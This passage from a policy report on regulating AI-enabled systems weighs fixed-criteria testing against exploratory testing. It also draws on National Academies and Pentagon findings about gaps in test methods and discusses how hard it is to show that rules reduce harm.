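Regulators have good reasons to prefer tests with criteria set in advance. If two companies' products undergo the same test, buyers can compare the results. Developers know what they have to achieve before they spend money, and an official can't invent a new requirement because he dislikes a product. If a product fails, the regulator can show a court the threshold and the result. An exploratory tester's finding is harder to use this way, because another tester might not have found it and a competitor's product might have the same fault.

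Testing against fixed criteria can also meet the statistician's requirement for new data. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, recommends testing a learned model against defined safety requirements, using data kept separate from its training data. A regulator can check whether a developer did this.

The main weakness is that developers learn to pass the test. Porter and colleagues want testable requirements in military contracts, but would keep the exact numerical criteria secret and developers away from the test sites. They also recommend several overlapping measures and a broader judgement of whether the system helps the mission succeed. Secrecy makes it harder to tailor a system to the test, but it is less fair to contractors, who can't be sure what they have to achieve. A better compromise may be to publish the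 requirement and the pass mark but keep the test cases secret, as school examiners do.

Criteria can also go out of date. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, recommends that Pentagon programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because a system can do well on technical measures and still perform poorly in the field. For security, Porter and colleagues suggest relying less on fixed lists of attacks and instead comparing how quickly an adversary can find a new weakness with how quickly the developer can repair it. The repeated attacks on KataGo support this approach.

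Enforceable rules don't always need a fixed test. Car manufacturers must recall vehicles with safety defects whether or not anyone had written a test for the defect, but this duty usually takes effect only after the vehicles are on the road. Before release, a regulator can require a developer to explore, to record what its testers tried and to respond to what they found. The EU's duty to document adversarial testing is one example. Such a requirement is easier to enforce than a demand to find every fault, but the records, like Bach's session sheets, can't prove that the testers searched well.

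An exploratory finding can then become a fixed criterion, as it did for the warehouse robots. A regulator can set a maximum failure rate for the fault and test every company's product on new cases. This is fairer than rejecting one product based on one session. But if the fault could kill someone, the regulator may have to restrict that product while it prepares the wider test.

### Where official bodies say methods are missing

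The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the US Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. A Pentagon testing official asked the committee, "How much testing is enough?" The rule of three and the bound after an update give part of the answer, but neither gives a testing schedule for a system that keeps learning while its surroundings change.

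The committee agreed with the official that the military should test any substantive update to a safety-critical system under realistic conditions, possibly in simulation, before fielding it. It expected the amount of testing to depend on the scope of the change, and thought later versions would usually need less. That is reasonable if "scope" means how much behaviour changes, but the emergent misalignment experiments showed that it is risky if "scope" means how much code or training data changes.

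The guidebook has since given military testers a catalogue of methods, but many gaps remain. The National Academies' *A Research Agenda to Bridge Machine Learning and Safety Engineering* (2025) found little in research, standards or engineering practice on evaluating learned systems once they are part of a larger product or already in operation. It called for new ways to manage change, because small changes to data, settings or surroundings can have very large effects.

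The same report distinguishes performance in expected conditions, in somewhat unusual ones, and in conditions nobody predicted. Researchers have concentrated on expected conditions and have recently given more attention to unusual ones, but they have largely neglected how systems recover from unpredicted ones. Formal proof can't yet fill this gap, because the leading verification methods work on neural networks far smaller than those in current use. The National Academies also want measures of safety for particular tasks and operating conditions, because general performance scores are usually not enough. In many cases, nobody yet knows what regulators who want fixed criteria should measure.

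### Have the rules improved outcomes?

There is very little evidence that any of these rules has reduced harm. There can't yet be results from compulsory use of the EU's high-risk rules. For the older rules, there seems to be no published comparison of accidents or injuries between similar systems that were subject to the rules and those that weren't.

The Department of Defense guidebook describes one case in which extra analysis found problems that required checks had missed. In 2023 a team examined plans to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after it had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team used system-theoretic process analysis, in which experts ask how each control action could cause harm if it came too early, too late or not at all. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the network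 and human controllers, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. This is good evidence that the mandatory processes left gaps. It doesn't show how many accidents the changes prevented, because nobody flew the aircraft under the old procedures. The team found the issues by analysis rather than by testing, so the case is only indirect evidence for exploratory testing.

Serious accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a rule works. Suppose one kind of accident happens ten times in the year before a rule takes effect and five times in the year after. If the rule had no effect, chance would produce a fall at least that large about 15 per cent of the time. A new rule may also lead companies to report more incidents, which could make a successful rule look like a failure.

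Regulators could get better evidence by planning comparisons before a rule takes effect. The FDA could compare recalls and injury reports for updates made under change plans with those for similar updates that went through a new review. In the EU, the rules for high-risk systems will apply to stand-alone systems in December 2027, eight months before they apply to systems built into products, so researchers could compare the two groups during that period. The groups differ in many ways, so researchers would need to record incidents in both for some time before the first date.
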